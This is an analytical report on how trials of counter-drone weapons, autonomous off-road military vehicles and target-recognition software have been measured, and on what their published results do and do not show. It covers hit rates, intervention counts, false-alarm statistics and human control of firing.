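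The weather makes the Dutch result more impressive, and the company reported that it made no difference whether the drones hovered or moved. But the 67 tries weren't fully independent, because they involved only a few soldiers at one place over two days. Shephard's *Dutch Army tests SMASH counter-UAS solution* quotes a statement that all the targets were also brought down in another Dutch test, at ranges of up to 150 metres. Smart Shooter advertises "One Shot – One Hit", but its own count of up to three shots per drone supports a weaker claim.

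Several forces have found the evidence good enough to buy the sight. About 500 are in use across the British services. Roaten reports in *USMC to buy Smart Shooter fire control for interim capability* that the US Marines decided to buy 84 kits as a temporary measure before approving a formal requirement. The sight probably helps soldiers hit small drones at short range. A turret can't be assumed to have the same hit rate, because it may have to find drones by itself, shoot from a moving vehicle and hit targets several times as far away.

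### What can anyone conclude without the misses?

A count of hits gives almost no information about the hit rate without the number of attempts. If soldiers at Flytrap downed 36 drones, that could be 36 out of 40 attempts or 36 out of 400. An army can't use such a count to decide how many turrets a depot needs.

Even a reporter who sees every attempt may see too few to judge a weapon's hit rate. If Edda fired at only two drones in front of the Axios reporter and hit both, the result would support only the claim that its true hit rate is above 22 percent. A turret that hits half the time would pass such a demonstration one time in four. Edda's maker may also have chosen the easiest moment to invite the press.

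Past results are another reason for caution. DOT&E judged only 89 of 167 systems (53 percent) operationally effective in its reports for fiscal years 2016 to 2024, and 4 of 11 in fiscal year 2025. Those systems range from aircraft to software, so the rate doesn't apply directly to gun turrets, but many systems that their developers thought well of have done poorly in independent tests.

DOT&E says the performance details for both the 2019–20 test and the Stryker with guns and missiles are classified, but does not explain why. The likely reason is security. An enemy who learned that a turret rarely hits steeply diving drones, or takes four seconds to change targets, would plan attacks around those weaknesses. This is a strong reason to withhold results broken down by range, speed and manoeuvre.

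The risk of helping an enemy is a weaker reason to withhold all results than to withhold the details. An overall figure such as "41 of 60 drones stopped" would help an enemy far less, especially if it combined many test conditions. Testers could also disclose whether an independent team kept score and whether the targets dodged. Officials have sometimes released flattering numbers, including Morris's 80 percent and the US Navy's 92 percent for its Drone Killer Cartridge. If they are more willing to publish good results than bad ones, silence is a slight reason to suspect an unimpressive result, though many good results presumably stay secret too.

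Officials with clearance can read DOT&E's classified findings on the systems it has tested. But there is no public sign that anyone has independently assessed Edda, Bullfrog or Bumblebee. Their missing hit rates may be secret, or nobody outside the programmes may have measured them.

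## What have trials of autonomous ground vehicles shown?

In the early 2000s, the best robots in a US research programme crossed desert at about half walking pace. By late 2023, driverless vehicles in a later programme reached 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) on rough ground that was new to their developers. But published results from recent trials rarely include how often a person had to step in, so it is hard to tell how much an army could rely on such a vehicle. The older tests are in some ways better evidence, because independent testers ran them and published measurements.

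### Why is driving off-road hard for software?

On a road, a self-driving car can use lane markings, a detailed map and usually a good satellite signal. Off-road, the software has to work out where the vehicle can go. It typically combines data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a map of the nearby ground. It then scores each patch, with higher scores for ground that looks slower or riskier, and steers along the path with the lowest total. A wrong score can send the vehicle into a bog or stop it in front of harmless grass.

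Soft ground is difficult because these sensors measure its shape and colour, not its strength. In 2020 the director of the US Army's ground vehicle research centre said the Army had no sensor that could tell a small puddle from one eight feet (2.4 metres) deep, according to AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*. Vegetation is similarly difficult because a heavy vehicle can push through tall grass, but the grass may hide a stump. The vehicle will keep stopping if its software treats all grass as solid, and will eventually hit something if the software treats it all as soft.

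Ditches are hard to detect in time to stop. If a lidar sits 2 metres above the ground and a ditch 1 metre wide is 22 metres ahead, the near edge hides all but the top 9 centimetres of the far wall. A rock of the same size would be in plain view. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second needs about 22 metres to stop on loose ground, if the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the vehicle by 3 metres per second every second. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale off-road truck whose software limits it to about 10 metres a second. Beyond that speed, motion smears the sensor data and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react.

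Maps are of limited help because they can miss small or recent obstacles. At a scale of 1:50,000, a ditch 2 metres wide would be only 0.04 millimetres across, and shell craters from the previous night would not appear at all.

The radio link to an operator is also unreliable. In the 2020 trials that AFCEA describes, a robot could go a little over a kilometre from its controller on flat ground, and dense forest made it hard to extend the range. The Army hoped that a relay on a tethered drone would increase this to 1,500 or 2,000 metres in good conditions. *AlphaTruck* sensibly concludes that all the driving software has to run on the vehicle.

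### What should testers measure?

The most useful single measure is probably the average distance a vehicle travels between interventions, when a human has to take over, correct or stop it. *TravSUITE* (2026) reports a trial of navigation software in snow that counted each time a safety operator had to correct the robot. The operator then steered it past the obstacle by remote control and switched the software back on. The researchers counted collisions separately from cases where the robot only got stuck, because better planning can fix many of the latter.

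Intervention counts from different trials are hard to compare because a nervous safety operator will step in sooner than a relaxed one, and a ploughed field is much easier to drive across than a wood. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, compared the number and type of interventions in arid and wooded terrain. They also measured how long operators needed to understand the vehicle's situation, which is part of the time every intervention takes.

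Average speed can mislead if testers count only the time when the software is driving. A vehicle that drives at 20 km/h for 10 minutes and then waits 20 minutes for help averages 20 km/h by this measure but covers only 3.3 km in half an hour. The share of the distance driven autonomously can also mislead, because a tenth of the route not driven autonomously may take half the time. Testers should therefore also record how long the vehicle spends under remote control.

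To test how a vehicle recovers from a lost link, testers can cut the radio without warning. They can then record whether the vehicle stops, carries on or returns to where it last had a signal, and how long the operator takes to regain control. Australia, Britain and the United States looked for weaknesses of this general kind in robotic vehicles and their sensors during TORVICE, a 2023 trial in Australia. The governments described the missions but do not seem to have published failure rates. There do not seem to be public intervention counts from Chinese trials either.

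### One operator and four vehicles

If four supply vehicles each drive 40 km at 20 km/h and need an intervention every 5 km on average, each will need 8 interventions, or 32 in all. The trip would take two hours without stops, so the group would need an intervention every 3 minutes 45 seconds on average.

If one operator looks after all four vehicles and each intervention takes two minutes on average, the interventions will take 64 minutes in total. If they come at random, about one in three will happen while the operator is busy with another vehicle, and a two-hour trip will take about 2 hours 23 minutes. If each intervention takes five minutes, the operator will be busy almost 80 percent of the time and the trip will take about 3 hours 20 minutes. A second operator would cut that to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

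Real convoys could do worse, because interventions aren't random. If all four vehicles follow the same route and the software can't get them across a particular creek, they will all stop there at about the same time.

Jamming makes the problem much more serious, because a vehicle that needs help and can't get it is stuck. A vehicle that averages one intervention every 5 km has only a 14 percent chance of crossing a 10 km jammed stretch without needing one. To have a 90 percent chance of driving the whole 40 km without one, it would need to average about 380 km between interventions. Demonstrating that average with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,140 km of driving without a single intervention.

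### PerceptOR and LAGR

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the first major tests of this kind in its Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR) programme. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments, whose 296 runs covered 130 km in 110 hours.

The test design was unusually strict. A group independent of the developers ran the tests, and the teams knew little about the courses in advance. In some experiments, the operators weren't allowed to see the course until testing had finished. An operator who had walked the course could steer the robot around a ditch from memory, without relying on its sensors.

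During the programme, the robots' emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22, and the data operators sent them over a given distance fell by a factor of 46. The data the robots sent back fell only by a factor of 3, so operators still received plenty of information while sending far fewer commands. By the end, the most reliable system typically drove 90 percent of the distance autonomously in desert terrain, at 66 centimetres a second. At that speed, the 40 km supply trip would take almost 17 hours.

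Desert was also easier than other terrain. Away from open ground and dirt roads, the PerceptOR robots repeatedly needed help. Their sensors had a short range, so they drove into natural dead ends, such as a gap in the trees that closes after 30 metres, and couldn't find the way out.

DARPA's next programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), ran from 2004 to 2008 and built on these tests. Each team received two identical robots about the size of a supermarket trolley. Roughly once a month, the teams sent new software to a government group, which ran it on its own robots on courses the teams didn't know.

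LAGR's main measure was speed relative to a standard program derived from PerceptOR. In the first phase a team had to beat that program by at least 10 percent, and all eight did. By the end, average autonomous speeds had roughly tripled, and the robots could use camera data from up to 100 metres away. Running every program on the same robot over the same course was a very good way to tell whether the software had improved, but it couldn't show how a heavy vehicle would perform in battle.

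Autonomous ground vehicles still have trouble with dead ends two decades later. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) reports tests of software that uses camera images to judge which way to try beyond the mapped area. Over five outdoor courses, the software needed 2 interventions, and a version trained on less data needed 6. An older method, which sometimes got stuck in dead ends, needed 8, and a simple baseline without the long-range judgement needed 16.

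The advantage over the baseline is convincing. The gap between 2 and 6 interventions is weaker evidence, because two equally good programs would produce a split at least that uneven about 29 percent of the time. Even the best method needed help about every 2 minutes 40 seconds, since it completed all five courses in about five and a half minutes.

### The Army's robotic combat vehicles

The US Army planned light, medium and heavy versions of a robotic combat vehicle to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), operators riding in other vehicles would control them, and the Army hoped better software might eventually let one operator control several.

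Soldiers first tested robotic combat vehicles in a month-long experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. They used two converted Bradley fighting vehicles to control four robots built on old M113 personnel carriers, as Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. Brigadier General Ross Coffman called the experiment "100% successful because we learned". Any experiment that taught the Army something would meet that standard, but the Army was fairly open about what had gone wrong.

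The robots could find their own way to a point that a soldier had marked on a map, and the map display was a success. The target-recognition software worked while the robot stood still, but did not yet work properly while it was moving. The robot's machine gun was not steady enough on rough ground.

Soldiers also lacked information that a driver gets without trying. AFCEA reports that a driver can feel a vehicle sinking into sand or starting to tip over, but someone controlling a robot from another vehicle cannot. The soldiers wanted to hear their robot as well, since the enemy might hear it too.

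The second experiment, at Fort Hood in 2022, was three times as large, with 12 robots and six control vehicles. Soldiers used them for reconnaissance and security tasks against a cavalry unit playing the enemy. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, lists three technologies that the first experiment had shown to be immature: the control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. A two-person crew could drive, shoot and communicate, but the Army concluded that technology had to reduce the mental burden on long operations. (Army researchers had studied the same burden in earlier field experiments, such as those in Schipani's *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*.)

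Both experiments had two robots for each control vehicle, a long way from one person supervising four.

The Army had hoped to field the Robotic Combat Vehicle as early as 2028, but it cancelled the programme in May 2025. A day after the Army announced a broad reorganisation, a general told staff to expect a halt, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Two senior officials then confirmed the decision in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellation "a real mistake" (Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*).

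The cancellation is only weak evidence that the robots had failed their trials. The Army ended programs for a helicopter engine and a reconnaissance drone in the same round of cuts, so money and changing priorities probably had a large influence on the decision.

### RACER

DARPA's largest recent effort in this field was Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency, or RACER, which began in 2021. It produced driving software that engineers could install on many kinds of vehicle. The first phase aimed for an average of 18 km/h with no more than one intervention every 2 km. Teams could use only a 1:50,000 map and satellite positioning, which was accurate to about 10 metres and might not always be available.

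In the third experiment, in March 2023, vehicles with nobody aboard completed more than 55 runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles. A safety operator followed in a chase vehicle, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle*.

The fourth experiment took place in Texas in late 2023. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports over 30 runs and more than 150 miles (240 km) of autonomous driving, at up to 30 miles an hour. The terrain had trees, rocks, creek crossings and hidden ditches. Neither of the two teams had driven or practiced there, or seen sensor data from the area, before the official runs. The vehicles did as well at night as during the day.

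These conditions make the Texas result more impressive than a much longer drive on a familiar course. But DARPA's account doesn't give the number of interventions, which would greatly affect how an army used the vehicles. At the first-phase target of one every 2 km, 240 km would include 120 interventions. If there were none, the result would support an average of at least 80 km between interventions.

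In November 2025 soldiers at the National Training Center in California used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle, playing the enemy against another unit. This was closer to an operational test, since ordinary troops gave the vehicles missions against a live opponent. A sergeant first class said the system was working very well for his unit's needs. The programme manager, Stuart Young, described robots replacing scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory (DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026)). The missing count of how often the vehicles needed help matters here too, because a vehicle that needs help every 5 km on average would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 15 km without any.

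Young also said the team could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. That would be useful to an army arriving in an unfamiliar country, but testers would have about a day to check that the retrained version had not become worse at something else.

### The British trial on Salisbury Plain

In June 2025 the British government announced a trial on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, in which one operator controlled three uncrewed vehicles (two ground vehicles and a drone) from a crewed vehicle. The uncrewed vehicles had cameras and automatic target recognition software, which detected and classified threats and reported them to the operator. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, ran the trial, and the defence company Thales designed and developed it.

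The government's announcement, *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations* (2025), calls this the first time in Britain that anyone had controlled such systems from a crewed command vehicle. The vehicles communicated through an extended version of Britain's standard electronic architecture for military vehicles, which NATO has also adopted. In principle, this would let an army move a sensor or program between vehicles without rebuilding the connections.

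The trial is good evidence that the parts can work together. It gives very little evidence of how well they work, because the government published no detection rate, false alarm rate or intervention count. A single operator might cope easily if the vehicles found 9 of 10 hidden targets and raised one false alarm an hour, but would have little time left for steering if they raised one a minute. It is also unclear how much of the driving the software did. The laboratory planned to try swarms of reconnaissance drones next, which would make the operator's workload even more important to measure.

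Britain has also tested autonomous resupply vehicles, under Project Theseus, Forces News reports.

### THeMIS and other trials in Europe

THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, is probably the best-known European ground robot. It can carry cargo, casualties or a remotely operated gun. Estonian soldiers took one to Mali in 2019 to carry supplies, where it had to cope with months of heat and rough ground. In 2022 the Dutch army sent armed THeMIS vehicles to Lithuania for experiments with its troops there, and soldiers controlled the guns. Neither deployment seems to have produced a public count of how often a human had to intervene, and both are better evidence of the vehicle's usefulness and durability than of its ability to drive itself.

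A common European test would help. The European Land Robot Trials bring together vehicles from different makers, and NATO researchers who want common standards for ground robots have influenced the trials, according to Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift*. LAGR's method would be worth copying in such a test, at least for the driving software.

American units have run several trials in Europe. At Vilseck in Germany, three companies demonstrated self-driving versions of Polaris off-road vehicles for supply, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation (Defence Blog, *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany*). In July 2025, the US Army assessed ULTRA, a self-driving vehicle from the American company Overland AI, during an exercise in the country of Georgia (Ostendorf 2025, *U.S. Army tests innovative autonomous tactical vehicle prototype*).

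Another ULTRA trial was reported in a little more detail, though the information comes from the company. Soldiers from three engineer brigades and an airborne brigade ran 15 missions with two vehicles. They did almost everything themselves, from planning routes to loading munitions, according to Defense and Munitions. That made the trial more realistic. If all 15 missions succeeded without outside help, the result would support a true success rate above 82 percent.

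### Are more informative trials coming?

The Pentagon has found ground robots harder to adopt than drones or uncrewed boats, partly because of rough terrain and obstacles (Harper, 2026). *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* describes GroundBreaker 1, a demonstration planned for October 2026 in North Dakota. Service members were to operate companies' vehicles in realistic field conditions and judge how useful they were. No results appear to be public yet.

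Ground vehicles are also worth testing in the cold, because snow covers ditches and changes their grip. The Army plans to test supply robots at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, according to Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*. The Army has also chosen six vendors for vehicles that would carry supplies to the infantry and bring back the wounded (John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). An assessment of robots that clear minefields is due in early 2027.

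The right standard for these vehicles depends partly on their price. Croxton (2026) reports in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American ground robots are more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys, which are cheap enough to lose. If a $20,000 robot is lost on one trip in five and a $500,000 robot on one trip in 50, losses average $4,000 per trip for the cheap robot and $10,000 for the expensive one. The cheap robot is therefore the better buy for carrying ammunition, provided that enough of it arrives, but it would be a terrible choice for carrying the wounded.

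Two retired soldiers quoted in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when it has enough systems doing enough different jobs. If they are right, trials with two or four vehicles leave out a large part of the problem. A brigade with 100 vehicles would also need 25 operators on duty at once to supervise them, if each operator handled four.

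### Who drives, and who fires?

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a DARPA demonstration with four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026. The demonstration is the clearest recent example of software driving while a person controls the weapons.

An operator used satellite images to send the vehicles towards a possible threat. One vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, its software detected a potential target and stopped the vehicle. Two of the others moved up to support it, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away. The operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

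The software handled driving and detection, and a person decided whether to fire. The operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to DARPA's account as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. This appears to be a semi-autonomous use of force under the American definitions. A Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), adds that DARPA planned more tests in December to collect soldiers' feedback.

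| Trial | Driving | Fire authority |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic combat vehicles, 2020 | Soldiers by remote control, or software between points on a map | Soldiers in the control vehicle |
| Salisbury Plain, 2025 | One operator, with an unknown amount of automation | No weapon reported |
| RACER with a mine-clearing charge, October 2025 | An autonomous vehicle | Unclear |
| RACER reconnaissance, November 2025 | Software, on missions set by soldiers | No weapon reported |
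| Fort Knox, October 2026 | Software | The operator |

A person also had to authorise the shots from the Edda shotgun turret on its self-driving truck. In another exercise, soldiers playing the enemy used experimental robots that could carry an anti-tank missile on a remotely operated mount, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise*. A soldier normally fires the weapon on such a mount.

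Driving software can still affect who gets hurt. RACER's larger vehicle weighs 12 tons and could kill someone by running them over. The software also affects what the operator knows, because it determines where the vehicle stops and which objects it reports. At Fort Knox, the operator could refuse to attack something the software had wrongly reported, but might never have learned about something it had missed.

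Jamming makes it harder to automate driving while keeping a human in control of firing. A vehicle with good driving software can continue its mission after losing its radio link, but an operator can no longer approve its shots. The army then has to either accept that the armed vehicle can't defend itself or let it fire without approval. The American exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and fire only at equipment already allows some automatic self-defence.

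Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this could cover a robot dog that carries supplies and a gun. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them to defend itself, even though tanks usually have people inside. None of the ground vehicle trials described here tested a robot in that situation.

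## How well do these weapons tell targets from everything else?

An armed robot that may fire only at equipment has to recognise equipment, and a turret guarding a depot has to ignore birds. Armies have published almost nothing about how often their software gets this wrong. The software can probably tell most drones from most birds when the view is good. Telling a friendly drone from a hostile one depends largely on information that cameras can't supply. No public trial seems to have measured whether a weapon can tell combatants from civilians.

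### From sensor data to a label

A recogniser is software that labels whatever the sensors detect, for example as a "quadcopter" or a "bird". Each type of sensor gives it different information. Radar measures an object's distance, speed and direction, and how strongly it reflects radio waves. A sensitive radar can also detect the small frequency shifts that spinning rotors cause, which differ from those of beating wings. An ordinary camera records shape and colour. An infrared camera records heat, so it can show a drone's warm motors at night, but it also shows the body heat of birds.

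A drone's image loses much of its detail with distance. If a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, a drone 30 centimetres wide spans about 34 pixels at 100 metres, 7 at 500 metres and 3 at a kilometre. At 7 pixels, a quadcopter and a crow both look like dark smudges, and the recogniser has to rely mostly on how they move.

Most modern image recognisers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. The network gives an object a raw score for each label, and a formula turns these into percentages that add up to 100. For example, raw scores of 2 for "drone", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "aeroplane" become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The highest percentage is the confidence score.

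That score isn't necessarily the chance that the label is right. A network with only those three labels must divide 100 percent among them, even when the object is a party balloon, and it may give one of them a very high score. Designers can add a label for "something else", but they can't collect examples of every object it would have to cover.

To check the scores, testers can take all the objects that scored about 90 percent for "drone" and count how many were drones. If about 90 in 100 were, the recogniser is well calibrated at that level, at least under the test conditions.

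Recognisers usually combine many frames of video before labelling an object. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a false detection in 1 frame out of 10,000 would produce about 11 an hour. Requiring the same label in five frames in a row removes most random errors and takes only a sixth of a second. It does little to prevent errors that last longer, such as when a gliding gull looks like a fixed-wing drone for ten seconds.

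### Why two alarms in three can be false

Suppose a turret's sensors track 1,000 objects near a depot over several weeks, and 10 of them are hostile drones. Its recogniser flags 95 percent of the hostile drones and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. On average, that gives 9.5 real alarms and about 20 false ones (2 percent of 990), so about a third of the alarms are real.

Testers describe such a result with three measures:

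- Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags (95 percent here).
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags (2 percent).
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real (32 percent).

Precision depends on the software and on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are hostile, *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In a mass attack where 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the same recogniser would raise 475 real alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98 percent.

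Precision on a test range is a poor guide to precision at a depot, where target drones may be much rarer. Testers who fly one decoy for every target drone could correctly report 98 percent precision, while a sentry using the same software at a depot in a quiet month would find that most alarms were false.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can mislead even more. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled weapons lists it alongside precision and recall. The recogniser at the quiet depot is 98 percent accurate, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate, because 990 of the 1,000 objects are harmless.

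The engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, without lowering recall, for 90 percent of the quiet depot's alarms to be real. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system had reached that rate, testers would have to run it on about 2,800 non-targets without a single false alarm. They can't control when birds fly past, so they would have to rely heavily on recordings, including the independent test data that developers never see.

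The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a non-target. If tracking software loses a gull four times and finds it again each time, it may record five harmless objects instead of one. A company could lower its rate by including thousands of distant clouds that no recogniser would mistake for a drone. The number of false alarms per hour at a named site is harder to manipulate and closer to what the crew cares about.

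### Moving the threshold

The software raises an alarm when the confidence score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile drones and produces more false alarms. For the quiet depot, three settings might give these averages:

| Threshold | Hostile drones flagged, out of 10 | Non-targets flagged, out of 990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
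| High | 8 | 2 | 80% |

Raising the threshold for classifying an object as a target reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better software or more information, such as data from a second sensor.

Suppose 1 percent of the objects a turret observes are hostile drones. Its radar and camera each have 95 percent recall and a 2 percent false alarm rate, and it raises an alarm only when both detect a hostile drone. If their errors were independent, the pair would flag about 90 percent of hostile drones and 0.04 percent of everything else, so about 96 percent of alarms would be real. But an object that triggers a false alarm on one sensor is more likely to trigger one on the other. If a quarter of the objects that trigger a false alarm on the radar also trigger one on the camera, only about 65 percent of alarms would be real.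 Testers therefore need to measure the pair's error rates directly instead of multiplying the rates for each sensor.

An army could set the threshold for firing from the cost of each kind of mistake. If a hostile drone that gets through does $100,000 of damage and a mistaken shot destroys a friendly drone worth $2,000, firing costs less on average than holding fire when the chance that the object is hostile exceeds about 2 percent. That calculation leaves out where the bullets land, which near a town could matter far more than the price of the drone. The threshold is also of little use if the software's probability estimates are poorly calibrated.

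No army should calculate a threshold for shooting at people in this way. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires troops to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, but a threshold that makes sense for cheap aircraft would be unlawful for people.

### Bird, friend or civilian?

"Target recognition" can mean at least three tasks, and success at an easy one says little about the harder ones.

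| Task | What makes the difference | Can sensors observe it? | Public trial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone or bird | Shape, heat and movement | Usually, if the object is close enough | Most systems detected drones adequately in 2019–20, but no error rates |
| Hostile or friendly drone | Who is flying it, and why | Rarely, without a signal or a flight plan | No error rates |
| Combatant or civilian | Legal status and current behaviour | Only in part | No error rates |

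Telling drones from birds depends on physical differences, such as rotors versus wings. Engineers can film both, and testers know which objects are drones because they launched them. Even so, the trials of Edda, Bullfrog and Bumblebee produced no public count of birds correctly ignored. Testers cannot measure this in a trial where no birds are present.

Two identical quadcopters can belong to opposite sides, so a better camera may not help a turret tell them apart. The turret needs other information, such as a coded signal from the friendly drone or a list of planned flights. Suppose 200 friendly drones and 10 hostile ones pass a turret that treats any drone without the right signal as hostile. If the signal fails on 3 percent of the friendly drones, 6 of the turret's 16 alarms will be for friendly drones. If jamming raises the failure rate to 30 percent, friendly drones will cause 60 of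 its 70 alarms.

Mistaking a hostile target for a friendly one can be just as deadly. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and Defense One (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that air-defence troops had taken it for a friendly one. A stricter threshold for classing a drone as hostile would have made such an error more likely. US Central Command later experimented with sharing data between sensors, and an official involved hoped to use the results to more quickly tag drones as hostile or not.

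Distinguishing combatants from civilians is much harder because the categories are legal. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target within seconds, while still in uniform. A civilian may lose protection by joining the fighting and regain it afterwards. Finding people with rifles is a clear visual task, but it doesn't establish who is a lawful target, because a farmer may carry a rifle and a fighter may be without one.

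When combatants are rare, a larger share of the people a recogniser flags will be civilians. If 5 of the 500 people in a village are combatants, a recogniser with the same error rates as the depot turret would flag about 15 people, 10 of them civilians. Nobody has shown that a recogniser could achieve even those error rates with people.

It would also be difficult to test fairly whether software can judge which people are lawful targets. Actors on a range can play fighters and shopkeepers, but the software might learn to recognise their costumes. In a real village, investigators may need weeks to establish who someone was, and sometimes they never find out. The company footage of Bullfrog tracking targets on the ground is therefore not evidence of whether software could make that judgement.

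### When the viewing angle changes

Recognisers can also fail at a task they have already learned when the conditions change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that had done well at finding missiles in perfect conditions. After what *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls a "subtle tweak", its success rate was about 25 percent, rather than the 90 percent in the headline.

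According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and then had to find several from almost directly above. The number of missiles and the angle both changed, so it isn't clear how much each change affected its performance. The two accounts also differ on whether the missiles were surface-to-air or surface-to-surface.

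HotHardware reports that Simpson was not surprised by the low accuracy and did not think it was the most worrying part. The false confidence is arguably worse. When a recogniser gives unfamiliar pictures low confidence scores, an operator can work around the problem, for example by checking those pictures by eye, but a high score on a wrong label gives the operator no warning.

This is one anecdote about an experimental program, with no published number of trials, and recognisers have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't give an error rate for any weapon in use today. But a turret can face a similar change of angle within a single engagement. A quadcopter looks like a thin bar from the side and a cross from below. If most of the training pictures show drones flying past, the recogniser may do worst against the most important target, a drone diving straight at the turret.

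Testers can check for this fairly cheaply by showing the software the same drone from every angle, plotting the hit rate and confidence score at each, and looking for angles where the hit rate drops but the confidence score doesn't. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends boundary testing, a search for conditions where performance changes sharply.

### Snow, camouflage and the wrong targets

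Taskforce Drones, a Swiss defence ministry group, tested small attack and defence drones at the Hinterrhein shooting range in the Alps from December 8 to 19, 2025. Its managing director, Kai Holtmann, told Janes that patchy backgrounds of snow and mountain had caused many difficulties with target recognition, and called the conditions "cumbersome for camera-based automated flights" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Taskforce Drones plans to hold UAS technical trials in autumn 2026*).

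Patchy snow could make a drone harder to track than an even covering would. Suppose a grey drone reflects 40 percent of the light, snow reflects 90 percent and wet rock 15 percent. The drone looks dark against the snow and bright against the rock, so software that follows a dark shape has to start following a bright one when the drone crosses from snow to rock. Where thin snow over rock also reflects about 40 percent, the drone almost vanishes. Infrared might help, but cold snow and sun-warmed rock make an uneven background there too.

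The Swiss evidence concerns camera-guided drones, not gun turrets. A turret on a plain mostly views drones against the sky, where they are much easier to pick out. A turret on a ridge may look down on drones against the opposite slope, where the Swiss problem would apply.

Holtmann gave no error rates, and the trials may not have produced any. *Taskforce Drones tests the technological maturity of attack and defence drones* (2025), from the Swiss procurement office armasuisse, describes a market survey and a "qualitative assessment" using predefined flight scenarios and drones without live weapons. That is a reasonable way to find where the technology fails. Holtmann planned another standardised campaign for autumn 2026, and repeating the same flights over bare ground would show how much of the difficulty came from the snow.

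An enemy can deliberately make targets harder to recognise. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, as saying autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". That qualification is significant because he has an interest in selling such weapons. Crews who have lost tanks to drones will hang nets over the rest, and a recogniser that does well against uncovered tanks may then do badly.

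According to *Countering the Swarm* (2025), American tests of prototype counter-drone systems create a "false sense of confidence" because testers often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones. A trial with such a copy measures how well the software recognises the copy, which could be easier or harder to recognise than the real drone. For example, a large orange target drone stands out from the clouds, while a home-made copy might lack the radio signal that would help identify a real one.

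### Aided Target Recognition in the Middle East

In 2026 the US Army supplied prototypes of its Aided Target Recognition software to units in the Middle East, according to The Express Tribune's *US Army tests AI-powered targeting system to counter drones in Middle East* (2026). The software analyses video from ordinary and infrared cameras to identify and track possible hostile drones. It runs on small, low-power computers that can fit into existing weapons, so it doesn't need a link to a distant data centre. Radar would still detect drones at longer range.

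Engineers trained the algorithms on extensive observations of real drones in flight. This should help with the problem of unrealistic targets, though footage of drones over desert may not prepare the software to recognize them over Alpine snow.

The Army reported positive feedback from soldiers but published no recall, precision or false alarm rate. It also declined to name the units, the dates or the threats they faced, to avoid helping enemies evade the system. Soldiers can judge whether the display is useful and whether its false alarms bother them. They are less able to judge recall, because they may never learn about a drone that both they and the software missed.

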